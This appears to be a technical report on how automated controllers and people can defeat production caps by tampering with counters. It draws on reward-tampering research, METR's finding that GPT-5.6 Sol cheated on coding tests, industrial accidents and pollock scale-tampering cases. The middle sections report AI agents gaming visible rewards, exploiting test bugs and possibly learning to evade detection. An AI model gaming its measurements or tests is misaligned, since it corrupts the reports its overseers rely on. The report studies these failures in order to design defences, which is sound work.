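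In decoupled approval, a supervisor scores actions that the agent proposes, and the agent draws its proposal and its actual move separately. If the move shifts a block and falsifies the score, that score goes to an unrelated proposal, so on average the agent doesn't learn to repeat the move. The proof assumes that the error is the same whatever the agent proposed. Engineers could use this idea by scoring a controller's proposed settings instead of rewarding it for the sales that follow. However, the experiment's supervisor was unusually good because it was a network trained on the true rewards, and a factory with access to the true count wouldn't need such a supervisor.

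A plant that takes several measurements can still get a wrong count if a controller can influence all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets of text and computer code for studying this problem. In one, a short program may remove a diamond from a virtual vault. Three checks then test the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond and still make all three checks pass.

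The detectors were trained on the results of the checks, without labels for whether the diamond was there. They also had a "trusted" set of simple cases in which the checks were always right. A detector's score was the chance that it would rank a real diamond above a fake one. Several methods beat the simple baselines on three of the datasets, but on the fourth, where the task was to judge whether programs worked correctly, none came close to a model trained on the true answers.

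One of the better methods learned from cases where the checks disagreed, because partly successful tampering leaves traces. A factory could similarly study the weeks when its count and feedstock figures conflict, and use weeks with a hand count as its trusted set. But Roger and colleagues created the tampering in their datasets by hand, so their results don't show how well a detector would catch methods that an AI discovered itself.

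### Language models and their scores

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward but 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both, so it apparently gained nothing from the bucket. The prompts didn't mention tomatoes or watering, and no model was trained on the task, so GPT-5-mini's gap may partly reflect confusion about what to do.

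Their training experiments are stronger evidence. In a boat race, the reward goes up whenever the boat enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so the boat can earn points by moving back and forth over one tile, like a unit that passes the same counter repeatedly. Before training, four small models performed poorly and showed no such gap between the two scores. After training on the visible reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points on it but scored close to zero for progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the larger model's run early to save money, but optimising for the faulty reward had already produced the gap.

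Much more capable models also game their scores, even when testers forbid it. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up (METR, 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The test had more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR wanted to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

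| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The result changes more than twentyfold depending on how the evaluators treat suspect data. Plant operators who suspect that a controller has influenced its counter must similarly decide how to treat the affected hours. As with gaps in the record, the safe option is to assume that the plant was producing at top speed.

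OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its own documentation that the model cheats. METR thinks the cheating rate may depend partly on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

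METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that testers would also detect worse tendencies. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, a plant shouldn't treat fewer tampering alarms after a controller update as proof of improvement until someone has counted units by hand.

### From software tests to a factory

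None of these experiments involved a production line, and the percentages don't predict how often a plant controller would interfere with its counter. The REALab agents had about 100 million steps to learn, while a controller that tries one new setting a day gets 365 trials a year. Such a controller would be unlikely to discover a long, unusual sequence of actions by chance, but it could easily find which of four line speeds makes the count least accurate.

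Training in a simulator gives the controller many more trials, but if the simulated counter is perfect, the controller can't learn during that training to exploit the real counter's misses. It could still learn to later, when engineers let it adjust its settings on the real line. A capable language model might need few trials, since it could work out a weakness from the manuals. In all these cases, a clean test result is only limited reassurance. Leike and colleagues warn that such tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

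### Who may change the counter

Kumar and colleagues observe that tampering is harder when the feedback mechanism is separate from the things an agent needs to handle. In many robotics experiments, for example, the robot works in a different area from the computers that calculate its reward. A production counter has to be on the line, but the controller doesn't need to be able to change the counter's settings or memory.

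| Task | Risk if the controller does it alone | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the counter | A reset can restore up to 7,000 units of allowance | The controller resets a job counter, while the cap reads a separate total that it can't change |
| Recalibrate the counter | Setting it 3% too low adds 216 units a week | Staff whose pay doesn't depend on output adjust it after a hand count |
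| Move the sensor or open a new lane | Some goods may no longer pass the counter | The line stays off until someone has sent a known number of units down every lane |
| Retrain a camera's model | Units that the old model missed may become part of the background | People label randomly chosen video, and the controller doesn't select the clips |

The controller should also use only speeds and spacings at which the counter has been tested, and it should not control the cleaning schedule. Under these rules, a plant that normally runs without people would have to bring in staff for each recalibration, and its managers may be tempted to let the controller do it at night.

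Dividing the tasks doesn't help if the controller can log in with an administrator's password, or if the person who approves its requests never checks them. It is safe to let the controller report suspected faults and stop the line, since neither action lets the plant exceed its limit.

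## Accident and incident investigations

In 2005, wrong readings helped cause explosions at a refinery in Texas and a fuel depot near London, and hid a large leak at a nuclear plant in north-west England. Each site had a limit on how much liquid a tank, tower or pit could safely hold, though none had a production cap or an AI controller. Staff at each site relied on an instrument that read too low. Investigators later worked out the true quantities and how people came to trust the wrong readings.

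### A frozen gauge at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead stored petrol and other fuels that arrived by pipeline. Two British regulators, one for workplace safety and one for the environment, investigated the explosion there together as the "Competent Authority". According to their report, *Buncefield*, Tank 912 held up to 6 million litres and had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the fuel level on a control room screen and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent switch, set above all three, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

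| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, Saturday 10 December | Petrol starts to flow into Tank 912 |
| 03:05, Sunday 11 December | The gauge freezes while the tank keeps filling |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the tank's roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

Once the gauge froze, its three alarms were useless, because they all depended on a reading that had stopped rising. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to know when to act, so they had no reason to worry when none sounded. The flow rate was 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, so about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, entered the tank between the freeze and the overflow.

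Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapour cloud before the control room staff did. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by the time the cloud exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since the tank returned to service on 31 August after maintenance. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by "stowing" it, raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found the cause. Each time the reading came back, so the problem seemed to be over. The defect log did not show the repeated failures, and the operations manager didn't know how frequent they were.

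### The missing padlock

The independent switch had its own sensor and failed for a different reason. When the tank was nearly full, its floating lid should have lifted a hanging weight, which would have raised a magnet and tripped the switch. Technicians could test the switch by raising a lever on the outside, which moved the magnet as a full tank would.

The switch could also detect low levels, and technicians tested it for that use by lowering the lever. On a tank that needed high-level protection, a lowered lever disabled the switch. A padlock should have kept the lever horizontal between tests, but Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test or fall into it. The switch had been on the tank since July 2004, so it could have been disabled for up to 17 months.

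A proof test should reveal hidden faults, but the switch could pass this one and then be left disabled, so more frequent tests wouldn't have solved the problem. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. A production counter could fail in a similar way if a technician forgot and left it in test mode, and it omitted real units from the total. The technician could catch this by checking that the official total rises when ordinary production resumes.

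### Nothing to compare the gauge with

The supervisors controlled one of the three pipelines that supplied the depot, but the line filling Tank 912 belonged to a network run from elsewhere. The supervisors couldn't see its flow rate or whether it was running. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

Some supervisors used a small alarm clock to remind themselves that a tank was getting full. Multiplying time by flow rate is a reasonable cross-check on a gauge, but it doesn't work if the flow rate can change by 60% without notice. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm if the level didn't match the filling data. The Competent Authority thought such an alarm might have alerted staff to the frozen gauge in time.

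The stop action was faulty too. The red emergency button on the supervisors' screen for closing the tank valves had never worked, and several supervisors didn't know that. To stop the inflow from the outside network, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual alarm point on the neighbouring site.

The depot was also working close to its limits. Its throughput had risen fourfold since the late 1960s, and storage space was short. Supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the second alarm, and occasionally past the third. They also gave priority to the outside pipelines, because slowing or stopping them could incur a financial penalty. A plant that produces right up to its cap similarly leaves little room for a wrong reading.

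### A falling reading at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. The tower's level transmitter measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. The startup procedure called for a 50% reading, but operators usually kept the level much higher because it tended to drop during startup and a low level could damage other equipment.

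| Time | Reading | Level according to the reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 99% | About 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the transmitter's calibration was based on data sheets that probably dated from 1975. According to the journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, BP's own investigators found that the transmitter's signal slowly dropped while liquid completely covered it. Heating probably explains the drop. This kind of transmitter measures the liquid's upward push on a submerged weight. Once the weight is fully covered, the push depends only on the liquid's density, which decreases as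 the liquid warms.

The reading fell steadily, as the operator expected it to when the tower heated up, whereas a frozen reading might have made him suspicious. A frozen production counter can look similarly plausible because its seven-day total also falls gradually.

The tower also had a separate high-level alarm set to sound at 7.9 feet. It failed when the night shift filled the tower, but nobody noticed because the ordinary alarm had already gone off at 3:09 a.m. The ordinary alarm stayed on until the explosion, so it couldn't give any further warning as the level rose from 13 feet to 158. Workers couldn't check the level through the tower's sight glass either, because dark residue had made it unreadable for several years.

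Operators had reported problems with the transmitter and the sight glass before the restart. Supervisors put off repairing the transmitter because they thought there was too little time. The day before the explosion, technicians began testing the alarms, but a supervisor stopped them before they finished because the restart was about to begin. He then initialled the form to confirm that the checks were complete, so an auditor who read only the form would have concluded that the alarms worked.

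A simple material balance could have revealed the overfilling. The displays showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and about 4,100 leaving from the bottom, although the true outflow was probably zero. At those displayed rates, the tower would have gained about 2,000 barrels between 9:51 a.m. and 12:59 p.m., unless a lot of liquid had left from the top. Such a gain was hard to reconcile with a falling level reading. Investigators later used a material balance to calculate that the night shift had filled the tower to 13 feet.

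The crew first noticed a sudden rise in pressure, then heard over the radio that liquid was overflowing from the vent system. The explosion came about six minutes after the tower overflowed.

### Eight months of lost uranium at THORP

The leak at the THORP reprocessing plant injured nobody, but it resembles a production undercount more closely because it went on for months before accounting revealed it. Workers at THORP dissolved spent nuclear fuel in nitric acid and measured its uranium and plutonium in two suspended tanks. Livens and Bodel explain in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that one tank swayed when a jet stirred its contents, until a pipe broke where it joined the tank. The crack may have begun in July 2004. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* dates the final break to January 2005.

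By April, 83,000 litres of radioactive liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. Published figures for the lost uranium range from 19 to 22 tonnes. At the liquid's normal concentration of 250 grams of uranium per litre, 83,000 litres would contain about 21 tonnes. The liquid also contained about 160 kg of plutonium, enough for about 20 bombs. None of the liquid escaped from the cell.

The plant's safety case, the formal argument that its operations were safe, assumed that staff would discover such a leak within a few days. They took at least eight months, despite a series of warnings:

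| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2004 | A sample from the pit under the tanks contains 50 grams of uranium per litre | The result doesn't reach the people who could act on it |
| 26 November 2004 | A sample from a second pit contains 9 grams per litre | No recorded action |
| 15 January 2005 | The gauge in the first pit rises by 8 cm, and the cell warms by 3 °C | No recorded action |
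| 24 February 2005 | The second pit contains about 60 grams per litre | No recorded action |
| 17 March 2005 | Accounts for one batch of work show a 3% loss | Staff suspect a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Two other batches show losses of 3.9% and 9% | Staff ask for a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | The camera inspection finds the liquid | The leak becomes known |

The gauge in the first pit should have raised a high alarm. It needed some acid in the pit to work properly, and it raised a low alarm when there was too little. Staff found the right depth hard to maintain, so the gauge had been in low alarm 85% of the time since 2000. The safety case treated high alarms as important but not low ones, even though a gauge that reads too low can miss a leak.

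When engineers reset the gauge after the discovery, its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Livens and Bodel attribute the fault to a stuck float, which came free when someone tapped its tube. The maintenance instructions covered calibration and pressure but didn't mention the float. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) instead attributes the fault to a wrong air-flow setting, probably left over from earlier maintenance. Either way, a full test with liquid in the pit would have revealed the problem.

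The samples should have been even clearer evidence, because the pits normally contained only dilute acid and no uranium. But in August 2004 a computer link between the laboratory and the plant's management was down, so the laboratory faxed its result for someone to type in, and nobody did until the leak was discovered. The sampling equipment also often came back empty. Nuclear Engineering International reports that this had happened nine times at the first pit since July 2003, and that staff had tried again only twice. An empty sample cannot show whether there is a leak, but it is easy to mistake for a clean result.

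### Why staff blamed the paperwork

The plant's accountants compared the nuclear material in the incoming fuel with the amount that reached the measuring tanks and later stages. They did this to show that nobody had diverted plutonium, not to look for leaks, and the calculations could take more than a month after each batch. The difference normally stayed within 0.45%. For the first affected batch, processed in July and August 2004, it was initially 0.59%, which caused little concern.

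For the next batch, processed between September and January, the loss was 3%. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff still suspected an error in the complicated calculations. Early figures for a third batch seemed to support this suspicion because they showed no significant loss. Everyone the operating company's investigators interviewed had believed such a large loss had to be a paperwork error rather than a leak. After 11 years, they still thought of THORP as a new plant, built to a high standard.

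Their reasoning looks better if real leaks are much rarer than calculation errors. In an invented example, a leak affects one batch in 1,000 and a calculation error of this size affects one in 20, so an unexplained loss is 50 times as likely to come from an error. If an independent check would catch 90% of errors and finds none, an error is still five times as likely as a leak. But if a second batch gives the same result after the same kind of check, a continuing leak becomes about 40 times as likely as two separate errors. One discrepancy may therefore leave people unconvinced, but they should change their minds when it happens again. A mistake that affects both calculations would weaken this conclusion.

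The staff at THORP were also wrong about how rare leaks were. A similar leak, found in 1998, had gone unnoticed for years. An internal investigation had made 28 recommendations, mostly about monitoring the pits, but the company kept no record of how many it had carried out. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that the regulator found few of the older recommendations effectively in place.

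Even in April, the people running the plant didn't know why the accountants wanted a camera inspection. They postponed it because they thought the weekend shift had too much to do. A factory could avoid such delays by deciding in advance how large a discrepancy will stop the line, and by letting its accountants give the order.

### Skipped checks in the Therac-25

A software overflow can defeat a limit even when no sensor is faulty. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, relied on software for safety checks that earlier models had backed up with hardware. In January 1987, a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, gave a patient a massive overdose. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, then found an overflow fault in a one-byte variable.

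While the operator prepared a treatment, a routine ran repeatedly and added one to a one-byte variable on each pass. Whenever the variable was not zero, the program checked that the equipment shaping the beam was in the right position. One byte can store only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment while the equipment was in the wrong position, the beam could come on. The manufacturer fixed the fault by setting the variable to a constant nonzero value instead of adding to it.

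Ordinary testing could easily have missed this fault. If a tester left the equipment in the wrong position and pressed the button 100 times at random moments, the chance of hitting the fault would be only 32%. A 95% chance would take 766 presses. If the tester always put the equipment in the right position first, the fault would never show, because skipping the check would make no difference.

An earlier overdose in Tyler, Texas, involved a different software fault, but the machine also undercounted the radiation. The beam was so intense that it saturated the detectors, and the screen showed a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed the key to continue, so the patient received a second overdose. A production counter can likewise miss the most units when output is highest, because the units touch each other.

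### Four identical counters in the Boeing 787

In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if it stayed switched on for 248 days. Each of the four main generators had a control unit with a software counter that would overflow after that time, causing the unit to shut the generator down. The counter was probably a signed 32-bit integer that increased by one every hundredth of a second, which would overflow after 248.6 days.

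If the crew switched on all four generator control units together, their counters would overflow together, even in flight, so the four generators would not provide their usual redundancy. Boeing discovered the problem in a laboratory test, before it caused an accident. Until new software was ready, the agency required airlines to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days.

Restarting identical units on different days would keep this kind of fault from disabling all of them at once. A factory with two production counters could also stagger their restarts, although each restart needs the same precautions as any other reset.

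### 184 billion bitcoins

Bitcoin's rules cap the number of coins that can ever exist at about 21 million. In 2010, its software enforced this by limiting how many new coins each block of transactions could create and checking that every transaction, except the one creating those coins, paid out no more than it took in. If both rules worked, the total would stay below the cap without the software having to count all the coins.

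On 15 August 2010, somebody submitted a Bitcoin transaction that took in half a coin and paid out about 92.2 billion coins to each of two addresses. The software stored amounts as signed 64-bit integers, in units of a hundred-millionth of a coin. Each payment was just small enough to fit, but their sum overflowed and wrapped around to about −0.01 coins. Because that was less than half a coin, the transaction passed the check that it paid out no more than it took in. It created about 184 billion coins, almost 8,800 times Bitcoin's cap.

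This transaction overflowed a 64-bit counter in a single addition because the software accepted huge amounts from a stranger without checking that they were possible. A factory would never fill such a counter by adding one unit at a time, but a production system that accepts batch sizes from another program could have the same weakness. It should reject any batch larger than the line can make.

Thousands more computers running the same software would not have caught the error, because each would have made the same mistake. But anyone could read Bitcoin's public ledger, and users noticed the impossible amounts within hours. They had a reason to look, since extra coins would have reduced the value of their own. Developers quickly released a corrected version, and by the next day the network had replaced the faulty part of the ledger.

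### How the faults came to light

| Case | What revealed the problem | How long it stayed hidden | Was the backup independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield | People saw the vapour cloud | Gauge: about 3 hours; switch: up to 17 months | Separate sensor, but the same contractor and managers |
| Texas City | High pressure and an overflow | Failed alarm: about 10 hours | Separate alarm, but its checks were skipped with the others |
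| THORP | Material accounts | At least 8 months | The accounts used other measurements and other staff |
| Therac-25 | An overdose | Unknown | No hardware backup for the skipped check |
| Boeing 787 | A laboratory test | More than 3 years in service | Four units with the same software |
| Bitcoin | Users reading the public ledger | Flaw: about 19 months; extra coins: hours | Same software everywhere, but anyone could check the ledger |

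At Buncefield and Texas City, the excess became visible because the vessel was full. A factory that exceeds its production cap has no such physical limit as long as trucks keep taking the goods away. Its excess is more likely to come to light when someone later calculates a balance, as at THORP, or when outsiders can see the total, as with Bitcoin.

The separate gauge and switch at Buncefield gave less protection than their designs suggest. They worked on different principles, so one mechanical fault was unlikely to stop both. But Motherwell serviced the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. Competent Authority investigators also noted that faults in each device made the depot more dependent on the other. An engineer who estimated the share of common-cause failures from the hardware alone would have missed these connections.

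THORP's accounts were much more independent. A stuck float in the pit couldn't change the figures for incoming fuel, and the accountants did not have to keep the plant running. But the accountants produced results slowly and had no power to act on them alone. The ideal check on a production cap would be as independent as these accounts and as fast as an automatic stop.

### What investigations leave out

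These cases are good evidence of how limits fail, but not of how often. Investigators study failures that have become visible, usually because they caused serious harm. If another depot's gauge froze every week and its staff always noticed in time, nobody would write a public report about it. At Buncefield, a second busy petrol tank had operated without a working high-level switch for at least nine months, and the public probably knows this only because Tank 912 exploded.

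The selection also makes backups look worse than they are. Suppose that 1,000 tank gauges freeze during filling, and an independent switch stops the flow in 99% of cases. Ten tanks overflow, and investigators find that the switch failed in every one. Someone who read only those ten reports might conclude that such switches never work. To estimate the real failure rate, an engineer would need records of the other 990 cases, and such records can easily be incomplete, as Buncefield's defect log was.

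The bias is stronger for undercounts. An overflow of petrol is hard to miss, but 216 extra units a week may never prompt an investigation. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that a plant is complying. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, after the THORP leak, the regulator similarly warned senior managers not to treat the absence of incidents as proof that everything was in order.

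Missed warnings look clearer in hindsight because investigators know which signals mattered, while the people on shift had to pick them out from all the others. The gauge at THORP raised more than 100 alarms in the eight months to March 2005, and staff had seen low alarms for years without finding a leak. An engineer judging how useful an alarm would be on a production counter also needs to know how often it would go off when the count is correct.

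## Flow scales and fish quotas

Alaska's pollock fishery limits output much as a production cap does, and the companies under the limit run the instruments that measure their catch. Large trawlers called catcher-processors catch pollock and turn it into fillets, roe and surimi (the fish paste in imitation crab) on board. Each company may catch only a fixed amount. American Seafoods was allocated more than 185,000 tonnes in 2012, according to HeraldNet's *Seattle-based American Seafoods fined $2.7M*.

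### Weighing fish at sea

These ships don't deliver whole fish to shore, so the crew has to weigh the catch on board. The fish pass over a flow scale, which Joyce (2013), in *American Seafoods Faces Additional Scale-Tampering Charges*, describes as a five-foot section of conveyor belt that can weigh up to 100 tons an hour. The regulator is the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). At least once a day, the crew must run test material of known weight over the scale and calculate

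error = (flow scale weight − known weight) / known weight × 100

The scale passes if its error is within 3% either way, so it may read 400 kg as 388 kg and still pass. Faunce and Kingham (2020) note in *A Method to Identify Time Periods When Industry and Observer Scale Weights* that NMFS does not correct the catch for the error found in the test. A scale that always read 3% low would therefore pass every day and let a ship exceed its quota by about 3.1%, as with the 3% undercount in the example plant.

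The ships also carry observers, federally trained biologists who take random samples from nearly every haul. They weigh the samples on a separate platform scale, which compensates for the ship's motion and must be accurate to within 0.5%. If an observer records the flow scale's reading for the same fish, the two weights should match.

### NOAA's charges against American Seafoods

NOAA charged the company over one ship in January 2012 and two more in May 2013. These are the allegations as reported by KUCB's *American Seafoods Contesting Fine Over Fish-Weighing Infractions* (2012) and Joyce, with two of the penalties from NOAA's *Enforcement Actions* (2013):

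| Ship | Year of the hauls | Hauls with wrong weights | Largest error | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Dynasty | 2007 | 65 of 200 in one season | 70% low | $637,000 |
| Ocean Rover | 2011 | About 60 | 25% | $848,000 |
| Northern Eagle | 2012 | About 130 | 27% | $1,337,000 |

HeraldNet reports that the errors were often between 6% and 17%. By the formula N = L/(1 − u), those errors would let a ship catch 6% to 20% more than its quota. In the most extreme case, an observer on the American Dynasty found that the flow scale had weighed 238 pounds of fish as 73. A scale that reads 27% low lets a ship take 37% more fish than it declares, although Alaska Public Media reported the excess as up to 27%.

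An average haul is 80 to 100 tonnes, so the Northern Eagle's 130 hauls would come to about 11,700 tonnes. If the scale under-weighed every haul by 6% to 17%, it would have missed roughly 700 to 2,000 tonnes.

According to Fishermen's News, the cases began when observers noticed that the flow scales and their own platform scales gave different weights. On the American Dynasty, observers also repeatedly saw crew members adjust the flow scale and then found that it read low. KUCB reports that NOAA accused the crew of falsifying scale tests and of starting to process fish more than an hour before the time they had given the observer. Observers can't use a second scale to check fish that pass before they can sample them.

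Observers reported the first problems in 2007 and 2008, but NOAA didn't issue its first notice until about four years later. By then, according to the later charges, the Ocean Rover's scale had also been giving wrong readings.

### The settlement

American Seafoods disputed the first charges and asked for a hearing. In October 2014, it agreed to pay $1.75 million to settle all three cases. SeafoodSource's *American Seafoods settles scale-tampering cases* gives the original total as $2.8 million. It also quotes the company's president, Inge Andreassen, who said the cases highlighted how complex it is to operate and calibrate such sensitive equipment at sea.

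Deckboss, a blog about Alaska's fishing industry, later obtained the two-page agreement, in which the company "admits the facts constituting the violation". But because the cases were settled, no judge ruled on the size of the errors or on whether anyone had caused them deliberately. In its summary of the Northern Eagle charges, NOAA said the ship processed fish weighed on a scale outside the 3% limit and recorded inaccurate weights, but didn't mention tampering.

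### Daily reports, calibration logs and cameras

A month after the settlement, NMFS tightened its rules, citing "documented cases of fraud" without naming a company. The final rule (Federal Register, 2014) requires crews to use at least 400 kg of material in each daily test and to weigh it on the observer's platform scale during the test. Crews must report every test electronically within 24 hours, including failures, so officials can tell a scale that passes the first time from one that needs several attempts. Previously, crews filled in paper forms, which NMFS collected at the end of the year.

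A crew could set the scale correctly for the daily test and change it afterwards, so the flow scale has to log its last 1,000 calibrations, with the time and size of each change, as well as its last 1,000 faults and startups. Cameras must cover the whole path of the fish across the scale, the scale's display and every point where someone could adjust the scale. The ship has to keep the video for at least 120 days.

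One commenter asked how a longer log would help NMFS detect fraud as it happened. NMFS replied that a single bad calibration might be an accident but a pattern of them could indicate fraud. It expected to review the logs once a year. A ship could fish a whole season with an inaccurate scale before that review, although the daily test reports might give an earlier warning.

In an automated plant, the calibration log would probably be more useful than the cameras, because a controller could change the scale's settings without anything appearing on video.

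### Five ships out of 39

In 2013, observers began recording the weight of the same fish on both scales, but nobody analysed the results for years. Faunce and Kingham later examined 153,452 hauls that 39 ships made between 2014 and 2019. They assumed that the platform scale was right and used software to look for lasting changes in the difference between the two scales. The software could detect changes that lasted at least 29 hauls, or about six days of fishing.

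They report 12 "periods of concern" on five ships, when the flow scale read more than 3% low on average, though their table lists only nine. The average error was between 3% and 5% in eight of these and 11.3% in the other, a 12-day period in 2018. Observers had reported a possible violation in only two of the nine, so the statistics revealed problems that people on board had missed or not written up. If the ships were passing their daily tests at the time, as the rules require, a passed test was poor evidence that a scale would be accurate over the following day.

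These results give a better idea of how common low readings are than the American Seafoods cases do, since those became known only because something had gone wrong. But Faunce and Kingham didn't investigate causes, so some of the five ships may have had faulty scales. They also removed outliers before the analysis, which could have excluded a reading as extreme as 73 pounds for an actual 238. An enforcement officer warned them that prosecutors might hesitate to act on averages only slightly beyond 3%, because individual readings varied so much.

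Faster analysis would limit the excess catch but could expose the observer to pressure from the captain and crew. Faunce and Kingham therefore suggest waiting at least 90 days, the longest an observer may stay on one ship, while leaving enough time to request the video before the 120 days are up. At a 3% undercount, a 90-day wait would let the example plant exceed its cap by about 2,800 units. A plant that compares two instruments automatically has no observer to protect, so it can compare them every day.

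### The Northern Eagle again

In March 2026, a new dispute arose over one of the same three ships, the Northern Eagle. NOAA's enforcement office had found large discrepancies between the ship's production reports and its electronic catch log. The Coast Guard boarded the ship on 26 March near Dutch Harbor, Alaska. Alaska Native News' *Coast Guard Cutter Waesche Seizes over $65,000 in unreported pollock roe*, which reprints the Coast Guard's press release, reports that the ship's "production weight" was 1,223 tonnes more than the catch in its log. It also reports that officers who watched the unloading counted 11,524 boxes of roe, compared with the 11,283 declared.

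The Coast Guard seized 5.4 tonnes of roe, equivalent to the 241 extra boxes. It also said it had evidence that the ship had underreported 12.4 tonnes of roe on an earlier voyage. In its release, the Coast Guard did not accuse anyone of tampering with the flow scale.

American Seafoods (2026) denied underreporting or hiding any catch or product. It said the 241 boxes reflected a routine difference between daily estimates and the final tally, and were a tiny share of the more than 72,000 on board. They made up about 0.3% of all boxes but 2.1% of the roe, which is worth about $12,000 a tonne.

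The company also said that its last daily report gave total production as 1,534 tonnes, within about 2.5 tonnes of what it unloaded. If 5.4 tonnes of roe were missing from the report, the ship must have overstated its other products by about 3 tonnes, so the total was close partly because the errors cancelled out. More importantly for the quota, both figures measure finished products, so they can agree even if the flow scale missed some of the fish.

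### Converting products back into fish

The 1,223 tonnes must refer to whole fish, because the ship unloaded only 1,537 tonnes of products. According to American Seafoods, officials estimated the catch from the finished products:

raw weight = product weight / recovery rate

The recovery rate is the share of a fish's weight that ends up in the product. For pollock, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Product Recovery Rates for Groundfish Species and Conversion Rates for Pacific Halibut* (2014) gives 0.21 for skinless, boneless fillets, 0.16 for surimi made in the first half of the year and 0.07 for roe. 100 tonnes of fillets therefore represent 476 tonnes of fish, while the 5.4 tonnes of undeclared roe that were seized represent about 77 tonnes, far too little to account for the 1,223 tonnes.

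Suppose, for illustration, that the ship's products had an overall recovery rate of 20% and that its log correctly showed a catch of 7,685 tonnes. An official who assumed a different rate would get these results:

| Assumed recovery rate | Calculated catch | Difference from the log |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 9,606 tonnes | +1,921 tonnes |
| 17% | 9,041 tonnes | +1,356 tonnes |
| 18% | 8,539 tonnes | +854 tonnes |
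| 20% | 7,685 tonnes | 0 |
| 22% | 6,986 tonnes | −699 tonnes |

An assumed rate of about 17.3% would produce a gap of 1,223 tonnes even with an accurate log. An error of less than three percentage points could explain the whole discrepancy.

The same error in the other direction could hide an undercount. If the true rate were 18%, the ship would have caught 8,539 tonnes. A flow scale that read 10% low would record 7,685 tonnes, and an official who assumed a rate of 20% would find no discrepancy.

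American Seafoods says the official rates are "generally much higher than actual achieved recovery rates", but that would make the gap larger. Dividing by a higher rate gives a lower catch, so if the official rates were too high, the officials' estimate would be too small and the real gap would be more than 1,223 tonnes. The company's defence works only if the official rates are lower than those the ship achieved, which is the opposite of what the company says. The ship's rates could be higher, since better machinery may get more product from each fish.

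### How old are the rates?

American Seafoods also says the rates are more than 40 years old, but the main pollock rates are closer to 30. Standard rates were already in use by 1989, when Low, Smoker and colleagues proposed a set that was essentially the same. NMFS later revised several pollock rates using production data from 1993 and 1994. It lowered the fillet rate from 0.22 to 0.21 and set the surimi rate at 0.16 for the first half of the year and 0.17 for the second. The 2014 regulations still contained these values.

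The data behind that revision also show roughly how much the rates normally vary. In the 1993 roe season, ships made 20,934 tonnes of surimi from 134,558 tonnes of pollock. Dividing the surimi weight by the standard rate of 0.16 gives a catch of 130,838 tonnes, which is 2.8% too low. For the 1994 season, the same calculation is 0.9% too high. The 1,223-tonne gap in the example above would be 16% of the catch, much more than this variation. But the surimi figures are averages over many ships, and one ship could differ more from the standard rate.

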